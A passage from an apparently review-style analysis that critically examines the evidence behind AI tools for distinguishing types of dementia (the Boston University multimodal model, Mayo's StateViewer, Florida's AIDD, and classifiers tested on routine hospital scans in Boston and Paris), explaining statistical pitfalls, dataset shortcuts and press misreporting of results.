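The 100 cases came from NACC patients held out from training: 15 with normal cognition, 15 with MCI and seven with each of the ten causes of dementia. Twelve neurologists read each patient's medical history, cognitive test results, daily functioning and, where possible, MRI scans. They gave each of the model's 13 categories a confidence score from 0 to 100.

Seven neuroradiologists (radiologists who specialize in the brain) did the same for 70 patients with dementia. They had only the MRI scans and each patient's age, gender, race and education, and they scored only the ten causes.

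The "AI-augmented" score is the simple average of the clinician's score and the model's. If a neurologist gave Lewy body dementia a 40 and the model gave it 0.80, the augmented score was 60. The clinicians never saw the model's output, so it could not have changed their diagnoses.

| Gain from averaging | 12 neurologists, 100 cases | 7 neuroradiologists, 70 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 26.25% | 16.19% |
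| Mean AUPR | 73.23% | 41.79% |
| AUROC for prion disease | 73% | 69% |
| AUROC for traumatic brain injury | 72% | Not significant |

The percentages are relative, so a 26% gain could mean a rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.88. It doesn't mean that doctors correctly diagnosed 26 more patients in every 100.

The mean also gives every category the same weight, although Alzheimer's disease is about 150 times as common as prion disease in the full dataset. If 26.25% is the simple average of the categories' gains, the neurologists' gain without prion disease and brain injury would be 15% to 18%, depending on whether the team averaged ten causes or all 13 categories. The neuroradiologists' gain without prion disease would be about 10%.

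### What averaging does by itself

Averaging two judges' scores usually improves them because some of their errors cancel. Suppose two equally good judges score patients for a disease. Each judge's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for patients without the disease and on 1 for patients with it. The AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(gap between the centers ÷ (√2 × standard deviation)),

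where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For one judge this is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging their scores leaves the gap at 1 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.71. The AUROC becomes Φ(1), or 0.84, an 11% gain, although neither judge knows more than before.

In this simple model, 11% is about the most that two equally accurate judges can gain, and they gain less if they tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the average reaches only 0.79.

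A second neurologist could provide the same benefit as the model in this example. All twelve neurologists scored the same cases, so Xue and colleagues could average the scores of pairs of neurologists and check whether a neurologist plus the model does better than two neurologists. They instead compared each neurologist's own scores with the same neurologist's augmented scores. A comparison with the model alone would also help. If the model ranked patients better by itself than the average of its score and the neurologist's did, then adding the neurologist's score made the result worse, and "augmented neurologist" would be a misleading name.

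Averaging equal judges can't explain the whole gain, though. It could produce a gain of at most 11%, and the actual gain was 26% overall and 73% for prion disease. Xue and colleagues argue that the model had a real advantage on rarer causes. Its scores were significantly higher for patients with the condition than for those without it in 12 of the 13 categories, all except "other conditions". The neurologists' scores were significantly higher in nine, all except prion disease, brain injury, systemic factors and "other conditions". This comparison involves no averaging, so it is better evidence for the model than the 26% gain.

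### Prion disease and brain injury

An AUROC can't exceed 1, so a 73% gain means the neurologists' mean AUROC for prion disease without the model was at most 1 ÷ 1.73, or 0.58. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.58 for brain injury. The neurologists were therefore close to guessing on both, and a percentage gain from such a low baseline will look large.

Part of the reason may be how doctors give scores. Suppose a neurologist recognizes three of the seven prion patients, gives each of them an 80, and gives everyone else a 0. The neurologist raises no false alarms, but the other four prion patients tie with the 93 patients who don't have the disease. Ties count half, so the AUROC is only 0.71. Averaging these scores with those of a model that ranks the tied patients with an AUROC of 0.8 raises the overall AUROC to 0.89, a 24% gain, if the three recognized patients stay on top. The model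 has added information, but much of the gain comes from ordering patients whom the neurologist had ruled out.

In the first preprint, Xue and colleagues marked pairs of raters whose agreement they couldn't calculate because one or both had given every case the same score for a category.

According to one of the neurologists, the records also didn't show when symptoms began or how quickly they progressed, which the neurologists would have known in a clinic. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the main prion disease, usually progresses within months, so its speed is one of the strongest reasons to suspect it.

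The model's advantage on prion disease is harder to explain, because it was trained without diffusion scans. The clinicians received these scans where possible, and several described searching them for signs of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. In the first preprint's analysis of an earlier version of the model, the ten most influential features for prion disease included the patient's year of birth, use of an Alzheimer's drug and who had referred the patient to the center, but no MRI scans. NACC's prion patients had an average age of 60, compared with 76 for its Alzheimer's patients. Age alone would therefore help to separate the two groups, but it can't confirm prion disease in a particular 60-year-old.

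None of the ten most influential features for brain injury in that analysis concerned a head injury, and six were about how well the person managed everyday life, such as shopping or remembering appointments. A score that measures only general impairment can still do fairly well, because 30 of the 100 cases had no dementia. If a model gave the same high brain injury score to everyone with dementia and the same low score to everyone else, it would rank the seven patients with brain injury above the 30 people without dementia and tie them with the other 63, for an AUROC of 0.66. Averaging its scores with those of a neurologist who gave everyone a 0 would raise the neurologist's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.66, a 32% gain without any knowledge of brain injury.

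The neuroradiologists' result fits this explanation. All 70 of their cases had dementia, so the model couldn't improve their results by helping them detect it, and the gain for brain injury wasn't significant. But they worked from different information than the neurologists, so this is only weak evidence.

### Seven patients per disease

With seven patients who have a disease and 93 who don't, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to nearly 1. When Xue and colleagues tested the model on combinations of diseases, they required at least 25 patients with each combination to keep the variance of the AUROC below 0.01. By the same formula, the variance with seven patients could be as high as 0.036.

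The gain is less uncertain than each AUROC because the AUROCs with and without the model come from the same patients. But the significance tests don't address the shortage of patients. They compared the twelve neurologists' AUROCs before and after averaging their scores with the model's, so they show that the gain would probably recur if other neurologists scored the same patients, but not that it would recur with different patients. Every neurologist also got the same model scores, so if the model happened to do well on these seven prion patients, all twelve improved together.

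The team used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement, and didn't correct for the number of tests. It ran 46 tests, counting AUROC and AUPR for both groups of doctors, and about two would be significant by chance if the model added nothing. Since nearly all were significant, the missing correction is a smaller problem than the shortage of patients.

The mix of diseases was also unusual because cases were selected at random only within each category, although Xue and colleagues call them randomly selected. Prion disease made up 7% of the cases, compared with 0.2% of the full dataset. Since AUPR depends on prevalence, the 73% gain in AUPR applies only to this artificial mixture.

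### What the doctors' scores meant

Xue and colleagues published each clinician's own account of how they scored the cases, and the accounts differ a great deal. Consider a patient whose dementia comes mostly from Alzheimer's disease, with some damage to small blood vessels:

- **Neurologist 1** treated the scores as shares of the blame that add up to 100, so vascular dementia might get a 10.
- **Neurologist 11** gave at least 70 to any cause that was very likely to be present, even if it contributed little.
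- **Neurologist 2** often gave vascular disease a high score when it was visible on the scan, even if it couldn't explain the dementia by itself.

The neuroradiologists also differed in how they scored cases. One gave a 100 when highly confident, while another never gave a 100. A third usually gave no score for psychiatric conditions because scans can't normally show them.

These differences don't affect comparisons between doctors much, because the team calculated each doctor's AUROC separately and the AUROC depends only on the order of the patients. But they do affect the results of averaging a doctor's scores with the model's. A doctor whose scores run from 0 to 100 has far more influence on the average than one whose scores stay between 40 and 60, so the more cautious doctor's "augmented" ranking is mostly the model's.

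They also matter because the reference standard was the diagnosis made by NACC's clinicians. The model trained on tens of thousands of those diagnoses, so it could learn when NACC's clinicians usually list vascular disease as a cause. The neurologists had no such training. If Neurologist 2 gave vascular disease a high score and the NACC clinician had left it out, the score counted as an error, even if both doctors saw the same damage. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from familiarity with how NACC's clinicians diagnose.

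### How the university and the press described it

Xue and colleagues state in their methods that they averaged the scores, and in their abstract that the gain is in AUROC. People who repeated the result tended to leave out both details.

Boston University's *Diagnosing Different Forms of Dementia Now Possible Using AI* (2024), a release from the medical school, says AI can raise neurologists' accuracy by more than 26%. The release replaces AUROC with "accuracy" and describes doctors working "with the AI tool", but it does explain the averaging. Boston University's *This AI Software Can Make Diagnosing Dementia Easier and Faster for Doctors*, on the university's news site, leaves out that explanation. It says the researchers gave the cases to neurologists working alone and to "neurologists using the computer model", but there was no second group.

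The trade press repeated this version. Shryock (2024), in *AI tool improves diagnostic accuracy for dementia by 26%*, wrote of neurologists "assisted by the AI". The headline of Alzheimer Europe's *Artificial Intelligence based diagnosis support tool improves diagnostic confidence in neurologist assessments* (2024) instead reported a gain in confidence, which the study didn't measure, and the text said the model itself outperformed the neurologists by 26.25%. The University of Nebraska Medical Center quoted the abstract accurately and added that two of the neurologists who scored the cases were co-authors of the study.

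### What a test of assistance would measure

To find out whether the model helps, researchers would have to show doctors its output and record what they do with it. Each doctor would diagnose some cases alone and others with the tool, in random order, as in the later reader study of StateViewer, a tool that reads brain scans. The main result would be how many diagnoses changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

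Both numbers matter because doctors can defer to bad advice. Suppose a neurologist working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly and a model diagnoses 80. Both are right about 60 patients, only the neurologist is right about 10, and only the model is right about 20. A neurologist who always knew when to trust the model would reach 90. One who followed it only when it was wrong would fall to 60. If the neurologist accepted its correct advice in 5 of the 20 cases and its wrong advice in 8 of the 10, the result would be 67, worse than working alone. Averaging the neurologist's and model's scores can't show which would happen, because it assumes that every doctor gives the model's score the same weight as their own in every case.

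Clinicians accepted some of the wrong diagnoses in MEDRF's reports, so deference to the model is a realistic concern. A test should include enough cases in which the model is wrong to measure how often doctors who were right on their own switch to a wrong diagnosis.

Such a study would also need many more than seven patients per disease, a realistic mix of diseases, and a reference standard, such as autopsy or biomarkers, that doesn't come from the same kind of clinical record. A control group of doctors who receive a colleague's opinion would show whether the model helps more than a second opinion does. Xue and colleagues call for prospective studies and clinical trials, including studies that follow patients' outcomes.

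The study tested specialists, whereas UNMC describes the tool as an aid for practitioners who rarely see dementia and need to decide which patients to refer. These doctors may gain more from good advice than specialists would, but they are also less able to recognize when the advice is wrong.

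## StateViewer and AIDD: tools that read a single brain scan

Much of the Boston University model's input is earlier doctors' judgments. Two newer tools each use a single brain scan instead. StateViewer, from the Mayo Clinic, analyzes FDG-PET scans and covers nine forms of dementia. AIDD (Automated Imaging Differentiation for Dementia), from the University of Florida, analyzes diffusion MRI and is meant to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies. A scan-only tool doesn't need a full medical record, but it can't use the hallucinations or changes in alertness that would make a doctor suspect Lewy body disease.

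### How StateViewer compares scans

Barnard, Botha and colleagues (2025) describe StateViewer in *An FDG-PET-Based Machine Learning Framework to Support Neurologic Decision-Making*. The software compares a new patient's scan with a library of past scans and finds the most similar ones, a method called neighbor matching. If most of the close matches come from people with Lewy body dementia, that diagnosis gets a high probability. The doctor receives the probabilities and a color-coded map of the brain regions involved. According to the review *The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, the software lists up to three possible diagnoses, depending on the thresholds the user sets.

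The library holds scans from 3,671 people with an average age of 68. Each was scanned within 2.5 years of being diagnosed with one of nine syndromes or classed as unimpaired. The patients came from clinics, but most of the unimpaired people came from a population study. This makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in a clinic, where nearly everyone scanned has symptoms.

The nine categories are syndromes, or patterns of symptoms, and don't correspond one-to-one to nine diseases. David Jones, the neurologist who leads the project, told AARP in *AI That Reads PET Scans Can Distinguish Dementia Types* that dementias with different symptoms appear as different forms in StateViewer. One of the nine is posterior cortical atrophy, which first affects vision and spatial judgment and is usually caused by Alzheimer's disease. A doctor considering an amyloid-clearing drug for a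 patient with this syndrome would still need an amyloid test.

Another weakness is that the diagnostic labels may not be independent of the scans. In *Research suggests machine learning can assist clinicians with diagnoses, treatment*, the Mayo Clinic says it confirmed the diagnoses in the library through extensive evaluations, including long-term research follow-up and autopsy studies. But doctors commonly use FDG-PET as supporting evidence when they diagnose Alzheimer's, Lewy body and frontotemporal dementia. If a patient's doctors had seen the scan before making the diagnosis, it helped determine the label that the team later used to score StateViewer. This is another case of incorporation bias, this time involving a scan rather than a memory test.

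### What the 0.89 and 0.93 cover

Barnard and colleagues tested StateViewer with nested cross-validation, holding out one part of the data at a time and using only the rest to build and tune the software. Across the nine syndromes, its sensitivity was 0.89 and its AUROC was 0.93.

The Mayo Clinic press release says the tool helped researchers identify the type of dementia in 88% of cases. This figure is a sensitivity, which counts how often the software flags the right syndrome, even if it also flags wrong ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 0.89 imply a specificity of about 81%. At that specificity, the software would flag an average of one or two of the eight wrong syndromes for each patient. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over nine syndromes as a single curve, but it fits a tool that can list three possibilities.

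The team's external test used ADNI, whose dementia patients all had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. It can show whether StateViewer recognizes Alzheimer's in scans from other hospitals, but not whether it can tell Lewy body from frontotemporal dementia in them. For most of the nine syndromes, the evidence therefore comes from internal tests, as it did for the Boston University model's ten causes. Barnard and colleagues also acknowledge that their patients were a uniform group and in some respects unrepresentative of other populations.

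### The reader study

In Mayo's study, readers used the tool, whereas the Boston University comparison averaged doctors' scores with the model's. Mayo's readers had to tell posterior cortical atrophy from Lewy body dementia, which is hard because both conditions reduce sugar use in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, as Whitwell, Graff-Radford and colleagues explain in *18F-FDG PET in Posterior Cortical Atrophy and Dementia with Lewy Bodies*. The study compared this with the standard workflow, which AARP describes as a radiologist examining the raw images, sometimes with the help of statistical analysis.

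Readers using StateViewer had 3.3 ± 1.1 times greater odds of a correct diagnosis and worked nearly twice as fast. Neither the abstract nor Mayo's press releases give the number of readers or scans.

Odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. A reader who is right 60% of the time gets 60 right for every 40 wrong, so the odds are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 3.3 gives 4.95 right answers for every wrong one, which is an accuracy of 83% (4.95 ÷ 5.95). The odds are 3.3 times higher, but accuracy has risen by 23 percentage points, to about 1.4 times what it was.

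| Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with 3.3 times the odds | Extra correct diagnoses per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 27 |
| 60% | 83% | 23 |
| 70% | 89% | 19 |
| 80% | 93% | 13 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 |

An odds ratio of 3.3 can add at most 29 correct diagnoses per 100. It nearly triples accuracy only when correct answers are rare, as when a reader goes from being right 5% of the time to 15%. Someone guessing between two diseases is already right about half the time, so accuracy on that task can't double.

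For the reader who starts at 60% accuracy, the ends of the ±1.1 range (odds ratios of 2.2 and 4.4) give accuracies of 77% and 87%. If the ±1.1 is a standard error, the plausible range is wider.

The misreporting began at Mayo. Before the paper came out, Mayo's article on the project said StateViewer had helped clinicians "triple their diagnostic accuracy", and the June 2025 press release claimed "up to three times greater accuracy". AARP repeated that figure, as did ConsumerAffairs in *Mayo Clinic uses AI for faster dementia diagnosis*, which also described the reader study as "clinical trials". More than a year later, *How AI Could Help Doctors Diagnose the Right Dementia* (Spichak, 2026) said that radiologists with the tool were over three times more likely to be right. *Mayo Clinic AI Tool Allows Rapid, Precise Identification of 9 Types of Dementia* (Halsey, 2025) reported the odds correctly.

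A gain from 60% to 83% would still be large, but it applies to one pair of conditions. Mayo's own article calls this pair "an ideal situation to demonstrate the advantages" of machine learning because the two are hard to tell apart by eye. That gives readers more room to improve than they have on a typical scan. Some of the gain could also come from having numerical analysis every time, since readers in the comparison workflow had it only sometimes. A comparison with readers who always had standard statistical software would separate that effect from the benefit of neighbor matching.

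An older experiment suggests how much software might help with a broader question. In *Automated differential diagnosis of dementia syndromes using FDG PET and machine learning*, Perovnik, Vo and colleagues (2022) used 206 scans from one Slovenian hospital. The people scanned had Alzheimer's disease, Lewy body dementia, frontotemporal dementia or normal cognition. Two specialists, reading the scans together with the help of commercial analysis software, classified 78% correctly. A classifier using sugar uptake in 95 brain regions classified 86% correctly.

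The classifier found 87% of frontotemporal dementia cases, compared with 70% for the specialists, though there were only 23 such patients. But 17% of the scans it called normal belonged to people with dementia, compared with 5% for the specialists. The specialists could call a scan inconclusive, which counted against them, while the classifier had to pick one of the four answers. When the specialists named a disease, they were right slightly more often than the classifier.

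This supports using software alongside a reader. Jones told AARP that StateViewer and a clinician together do better than either alone, and the review of FDG-PET in frontotemporal dementia reports the same finding from tests of the tool.

### StateViewer at Mayo

Mayo began building the platform in 2019 and first used it for research. At a weekly case conference, specialists could review its output for patients at Mayo's Alzheimer's treatment clinic who had a PET scan. AARP later described the tool as in widespread use at Mayo, although Rethemeier, writing on Mayo's site in December 2025 (*2025 Research Highlights*), called it "still early in its use". By August 2026 it covered 14 dementias, according to Spichak, but the published scores cover only nine of them.

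One addition is normal pressure hydrocephalus. AARP describes a retired engineer who had declined for two years without a clear diagnosis. StateViewer's output pointed to hydrocephalus, and surgery to drain the excess fluid eased many of his symptoms. The case shows why finding a treatable cause matters, but one case can't show how often the tool suggests hydrocephalus in people who don't have it.

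Neurologists outside the project disagree about its value. Andrew Budson of the VA Boston Healthcare System told AARP that it could help with less common dementias but was "not a game changer", because doctors now prefer a specific biomarker for each disease. The objection is strong for Alzheimer's, which has blood tests, but weaker for Lewy body and frontotemporal dementia, which have none as well established. Paul Schulz of the University of Texas Health Science Center in Houston suggested that FDG-PET could reduce the need for amyloid PET. That seems optimistic, because FDG-PET has been much less specific than amyloid PET when checked against autopsy.

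Mayo was still working to commercialize StateViewer in August 2026. That month, the FDA cleared a different PET program, Cortechs.ai's NeuroQuant PET (*FDA Clears Cortechs.ai's NeuroQuant PET*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

### How AIDD uses water in the brain

Diffusion MRI measures the movement of water, which cell membranes and nerve fibers restrict inside healthy tissue. In the fluid between cells, water moves freely in every direction, and there is more of this free water where cells have died or tissue is inflamed. Software can separate the signal from each small block of the brain into a free part and a restricted part. According to the Mayo Clinic's *Study outlines possible tool for DLB diagnosis* (2025), earlier diffusion studies of Lewy body dementia gave varying results, and most didn't separate the two parts.

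The Florida group described an early version of its method in a conference abstract, *Diffusion MRI and Machine Learning Distinguish Alzheimer's Disease and Dementia with Lewy Bodies* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). For each of 233 brain regions, the software calculated the share of free water and how strongly the remaining water moved in one direction, which is a sign of intact nerve fibers. A support vector machine, an older and simpler method than a neural network, then used these values to classify the patient. It treats each patient as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups.

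The approach can work because the two diseases damage different parts of the brain. Lewy body dementia tends to spare the hippocampus and nearby tissue, where Alzheimer's shrinkage usually begins. A support vector machine can combine many such differences, including ones too small for a radiologist to notice.

### What the AIDD study tested

The full study, *Automated Imaging Differentiation for Dementia* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), was a retrospective study of existing scans. The University of Florida says the team analyzed 519 scans that several research centers had collected between 2007 and 2022. The team chose 387 of them, 129 each from people with Alzheimer's, people with dementia with Lewy bodies and healthy controls. It trained the tool on 80% of these and tested it on the rest.

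Spichak reports that AIDD distinguished the two dementias "99 percent of the time". The test set had only about 26 people with each disease, so a single mistake would lower accuracy to 98%. The 99% is therefore more likely to be an AUROC, the measure the group used in 2024. If so, AIDD ranked 99% of pairs of patients in the right order, which doesn't mean it diagnosed 99% of patients correctly.

Autopsies confirmed the diagnosis in a separate group of 13 patients, and AIDD was right about all 13. This is the best evidence in the study because the confirmed diagnoses didn't depend on a doctor's opinion, but the sample is very small. A tool that is right 90% of the time would get all 13 right about one time in four, and one that is right 80% of the time would do so about one time in 18.

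AIDD separated the two dementias from each other better than it separated dementia from healthy aging, for which Spichak gives a figure of "more than 90 percent". Usually, distinguishing patients from healthy people is easier. The two diseases may leave very different patterns of free water. But if most of the Lewy body scans came from different centers than the Alzheimer's scans, differences between scanners could also have helped the software tell the groups apart. A random 80/20 split wouldn't reveal this, because the test scans would come from the same centers as the training scans. The university says the team ran extensive validation experiments across scanners and centers, which is the right kind of check. A stricter check would use Alzheimer's and Lewy body patients from a single hospital that supplied no training data.

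### Why two diseases are easier than a clinic's patients

AIDD's main test measures how well it tells two diseases apart in patients known to have one of them, but a doctor doesn't know that in advance. Among the 1,920 brains in Wei and colleagues' autopsy data, only 928 (48%) had exactly one of the two diseases, and the rest had both or neither. If AIDD had to choose between the two diseases for everyone, its answer would be wrong or incomplete for more than half of the group, even if it got all 928 right.

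Equal group sizes also inflate the PPV. Suppose a tool has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity for Lewy body disease. In a test with equal numbers of people with and without the disease, 95% of those it flags would have it. Among the 928 people, it would correctly flag 133 of the 140 with Lewy body disease and wrongly flag 39 of the 788 with Alzheimer's, so the PPV would be 77%.

The choice of patients made the task easier still. Spichak says the people with dementia with Lewy bodies in the study had tested negative for amyloid. According to the AIDD paper's introduction, more than half of patients with Lewy body disease also have amyloid. The study therefore left out the patients who most resemble people with Alzheimer's. Spichak says the team will next check whether accuracy falls when it includes them.

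There is reason to expect that it will. In *More than Alzheimer's* (2026), another University of Florida group found that people with both diseases had broader and faster brain shrinkage than people with only one. A tool trained only on people with one disease or the other has no examples of that combined pattern.

The second Florida group sorted its participants by testing their spinal fluid for amyloid, tau and misfolded alpha-synuclein, the last detected with a seed amplification assay. The same tests would give AIDD a reference standard for living patients with mixed disease, who are far easier to recruit than patients who will have an autopsy. *Deep learning for FDG-PET classification in patients with Alzheimer's disease* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that includes mixed disease.

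### A clearance for a related tool

David Vaillancourt, who leads the AIDD work, told Spichak that the scan is a routine part of a dementia work-up. Diffusion MRI is common, but hospitals often use short versions that measure water movement in only three directions, too few to map free water the way AIDD does. Some clinics would need to change their scanning protocol.

The company neuropacs is commercializing AIDD. Its existing FDA-authorized product, also called neuropacs, distinguishes Parkinson's disease from two similar movement disorders, multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy. That product's evidence is stronger than AIDD's. The University of Florida's *Automated Imaging Differentiation for Parkinsonism* (2025) describes a prospective study at 21 sites between July 2021 and January 2024, and AIDD has had no comparable study.

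The authorization doesn't extend to dementia. The FDA (2026) states in its decision letter that doctors should use neuropacs only after ruling out other causes of the symptoms, including dementia with Lewy bodies. Doctors must therefore answer the question AIDD addresses by other means before using neuropacs. The FDA also requires devices of this type to be tested on data from their intended patients. For AIDD, that would mean people with mixed disease, other dementias and no clear diagnosis, in the proportions that a memory clinic sees.

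## Routine hospital scans: tests in Boston and Paris

Most dementia models learn from scans of research volunteers. In a review of machine learning for neurodegenerative diseases by Borchert and colleagues (2023), 71% of the studies relied on ADNI. Scans from ordinary hospital care come from a wider range of machines and settings, and from a wider range of patients, including many whom a research study would exclude. Either difference can lower a model's accuracy, and the remedies differ.

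### Different machines

MRI brightness has no fixed unit. The same brain can look lighter, darker or more sharply contrasted depending on the scanner's magnet, its manufacturer and the hospital's settings. ADNI's organizers gave every site closely matched settings, which makes the data cleaner but leaves a model trained on it unprepared for hospitals that use other settings.

Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, measured the effect with AVRA, a neural network trained to reproduce a radiologist's rating, from 0 to 4, of shrinkage in and around the hippocampus. Because the rating describes the scan rather than the disease, wrong diagnoses couldn't distort the result. One radiologist rated all 3,117 scans. The team measured agreement between AVRA and the radiologist with kappa, where 0 is the agreement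 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two radiologists typically reach 0.6 to 0.8.

After training on ADNI alone, AVRA scored 0.70 on new ADNI scans and 0.72 on a European research collection with similar scan settings. On scans from two European clinics, it scored 0.67 and 0.34. The scans from the lower-scoring clinic had visibly different tissue contrast, and AVRA consistently underestimated the shrinkage in them. A developer who tested it only at the other clinic would have concluded that it worked well outside ADNI.

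The team then replaced some of the ADNI training scans with scans from other sources, mainly clinics, and kept the total at 1,568. The more varied training data raised agreement from 0.34 to 0.58 in the clinic where it had been weak, and agreement on ADNI stayed at 0.70.

Performance fell similarly in a 2026 experiment on a task where the right answer is almost never in doubt. In *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, a network that predicted a person's sex from a scan had an AUROC of 1.00 in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, but between 0.83 and 0.93 in three other collections, depending on the collection and age group.

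### Different patients

ADNI excluded people with a history of head trauma, another neurological or psychiatric disorder, organ failure, or drug or alcohol abuse, but memory clinics see all of these patients. Some have a condition that mimics dementia, such as depression. Others have Alzheimer's disease together with strokes, or an old injury that changes the scan.

Mårtensson and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy volunteers would probably label Lewy body dementia as Alzheimer's, because the two diseases cause similar patterns of brain shrinkage. Adding patients with Lewy body dementia to the training data might correct this error, but adding scans from more varied scanners wouldn't.

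In *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center*, Morin, Samper-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) started with 992 consecutive patients at a Paris memory clinic but kept only 239, in eight diagnostic groups. They excluded 342, about a third, because of mixed disease, vascular disease or an unclear diagnosis. Most of the other exclusions were because the patient's MRI came from another center. Three neurologists had agreed on each diagnosis using symptoms, scans and proteins in spinal fluid, which is a better reference standard than a single doctor's label.

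The team trained a support vector machine, the type of classifier AIDD uses, to separate each pair of groups. It reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing. The results ranged from 52% for Lewy body dementia against late-onset Alzheimer's to 90% for early-onset Alzheimer's against people who had memory complaints but normal test results. Two neuroradiologists also did poorly on the Lewy body comparison, scoring 57% and 63%. The classifier scored 83% at distinguishing frontotemporal dementia from early-onset Alzheimer's, and the radiologists scored 72% and 75%.

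Earlier research studies had distinguished Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia with 84% to 90% accuracy. In the Paris clinic, accuracy was 83% for early-onset Alzheimer's and 73% for late-onset. Morin and colleagues suggest that it was lower because the clinic's scans were less uniform and its patients were at a slightly earlier stage of disease. Accuracy across the whole clinic would probably be lower still, because each test offered only two possible diagnoses and the third of patients who were hardest to diagnose had already been excluded.

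### How contrast agent gave away the diagnosis in Paris

The public hospitals of Greater Paris pool their records in a clinical data warehouse, which includes the brain MRIs of adults scanned at 39 hospitals. Bottani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia*, used it to test whether methods that do well on ADNI also work on routine scans. They identified patients with dementia from diagnostic codes in the hospital records.

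The classifiers did considerably worse on the hospital scans than on ADNI, and much of their remaining accuracy came from shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in one dataset but aren't signs of the disease. Two such cues, contrast agent and image quality, raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. The team described performance without these biases as "very poor".

Before some scans, staff inject a gadolinium-based contrast agent, which visibly changes the image and makes tumors, infections and inflammation easier to see. Whether a patient gets it can depend entirely on the doctor who orders the scan, as it did for the patients with cognitive impairment in *Detection rate of contrast-enhanced brain magnetic resonance imaging*, a single-hospital study. A doctor who suspects a tumor has more reason to order contrast than one who suspects Alzheimer's, so its presence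 in a scan can reveal what the doctor suspected.

Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with dementia and 55 of 100 patients without it had scans with contrast. A classifier that labels every scan without contrast "dementia" would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 55%. It would reach a balanced accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, without using any information about the brain. It would add nothing to the doctor's suspicion, and it would fail at a hospital with a different policy on contrast.

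Image quality may work similarly, since a confused patient can find it harder to lie still. For *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images* (2021), the Paris group graded 5,500 of the warehouse's scans by hand. They gave each scan a 0, 1 or 2 for tissue contrast, for motion and for noise, and classed it as low quality if any of the three grades was a 2.

The group has since worked on ways to reduce these differences. *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* describes software that converts a scan with contrast into an estimate of the same scan without it. *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses* (2024) describes quality checks trained partly on simulated image faults. Such tools make it easier to assemble balanced training data, but they may not be enough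 to make the classifiers useful, because the very poor results came after the team had removed the two biases.

### Up to 14 images from one Boston record

Leming and Im (2025), in *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, tried to train a model to ignore such cues. They trained it on 183,018 images from 11,015 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on 6,662 patients from Brigham and Women's Hospital and other sites. The abstract gives 125,493 test images from 1,003 sites, but the paper's breakdown for those 6,662 patients adds up to 102,473 images from at most 694 sites. The abstract's image count equals the images of the dementia group plus those of the excluded patients, so it is probably a mistake.

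A hospital record can include several kinds of MRI, a CT and a PET scan, and few patients have the same set. To handle this variation, the model uses a 3D vision transformer that divides each image into blocks and condenses it to 128 numbers. It stacks the results for up to 14 images, adds sex and ethnicity in the same format, and marks the patient's age at the time of the scan. It then estimates how likely the patient is to have each disease.

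Leming and Im used several methods to hide cues that aren't signs of disease:

- A second network tries to work out the patient's age and sex, the type of scan, its angle, its slice thickness and the scanning sequence from the 128 numbers. The image encoder learns to defeat it by making every image resemble the most common kind. A CT scan's numbers come to look like an MRI's, and a woman's like a man's.
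- Another part of the training pulls together images from patients with the same disease and pushes apart images that share only a technical feature.
- Each training batch contains patients with and without the disease from the same age distribution.

Age matching is essential here because the test patients without dementia averaged 42 years old, while those with MCI averaged 72. If both groups' ages follow bell curves, ranking patients by age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.96. *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI*, a Scottish study of health service scans, addressed this problem by pairing 259 people who later developed dementia with 259 controls of the same age and sex.

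To see how much the images contributed, Leming and Im also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on age, sex, ethnicity and scan settings alone. The full model's AUROC was higher by 0.275 for Lewy body dementia, 0.221 for Pick's disease (a form of frontotemporal dementia) and 0.154 for vascular dementia. The random forest's AUROC for Pick's disease was therefore about 0.60. Age alone would have scored much higher among unmatched patients, so knowing a patient's age evidently helped little in this test. The differences in AUROC are good evidence that the model gets information about these three diseases from the images.

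The model may still use some shortcuts. Leming and Im don't list contrast agent or image quality, the two cues that inflated the Paris results, among the masked features. The random forest didn't receive them either, so the comparison can't show their effect. The model also masks each image separately, so it may still be able to use the number of images in a record. Its accuracy rose with more images, which Leming and Im attribute to the extra information, but doctors may also order more scans when they suspect a brain disease.

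Masking probably had a drawback as well. The model did far worse with CT or PET alone than with MRI. Leming and Im think this happened partly because few patients had these scans and partly because a PET scan usually means that a doctor already suspects a memory disorder. Hiding that clue during training may have also removed some of the real information in PET images.

### The scores and the labels behind them

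For the dementias and MCI, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease to 0.94 for MCI. With only nine test patients, the Pick's figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to nearly 1. The training data included 24 patients with Pick's disease and 35 with Lewy body dementia.

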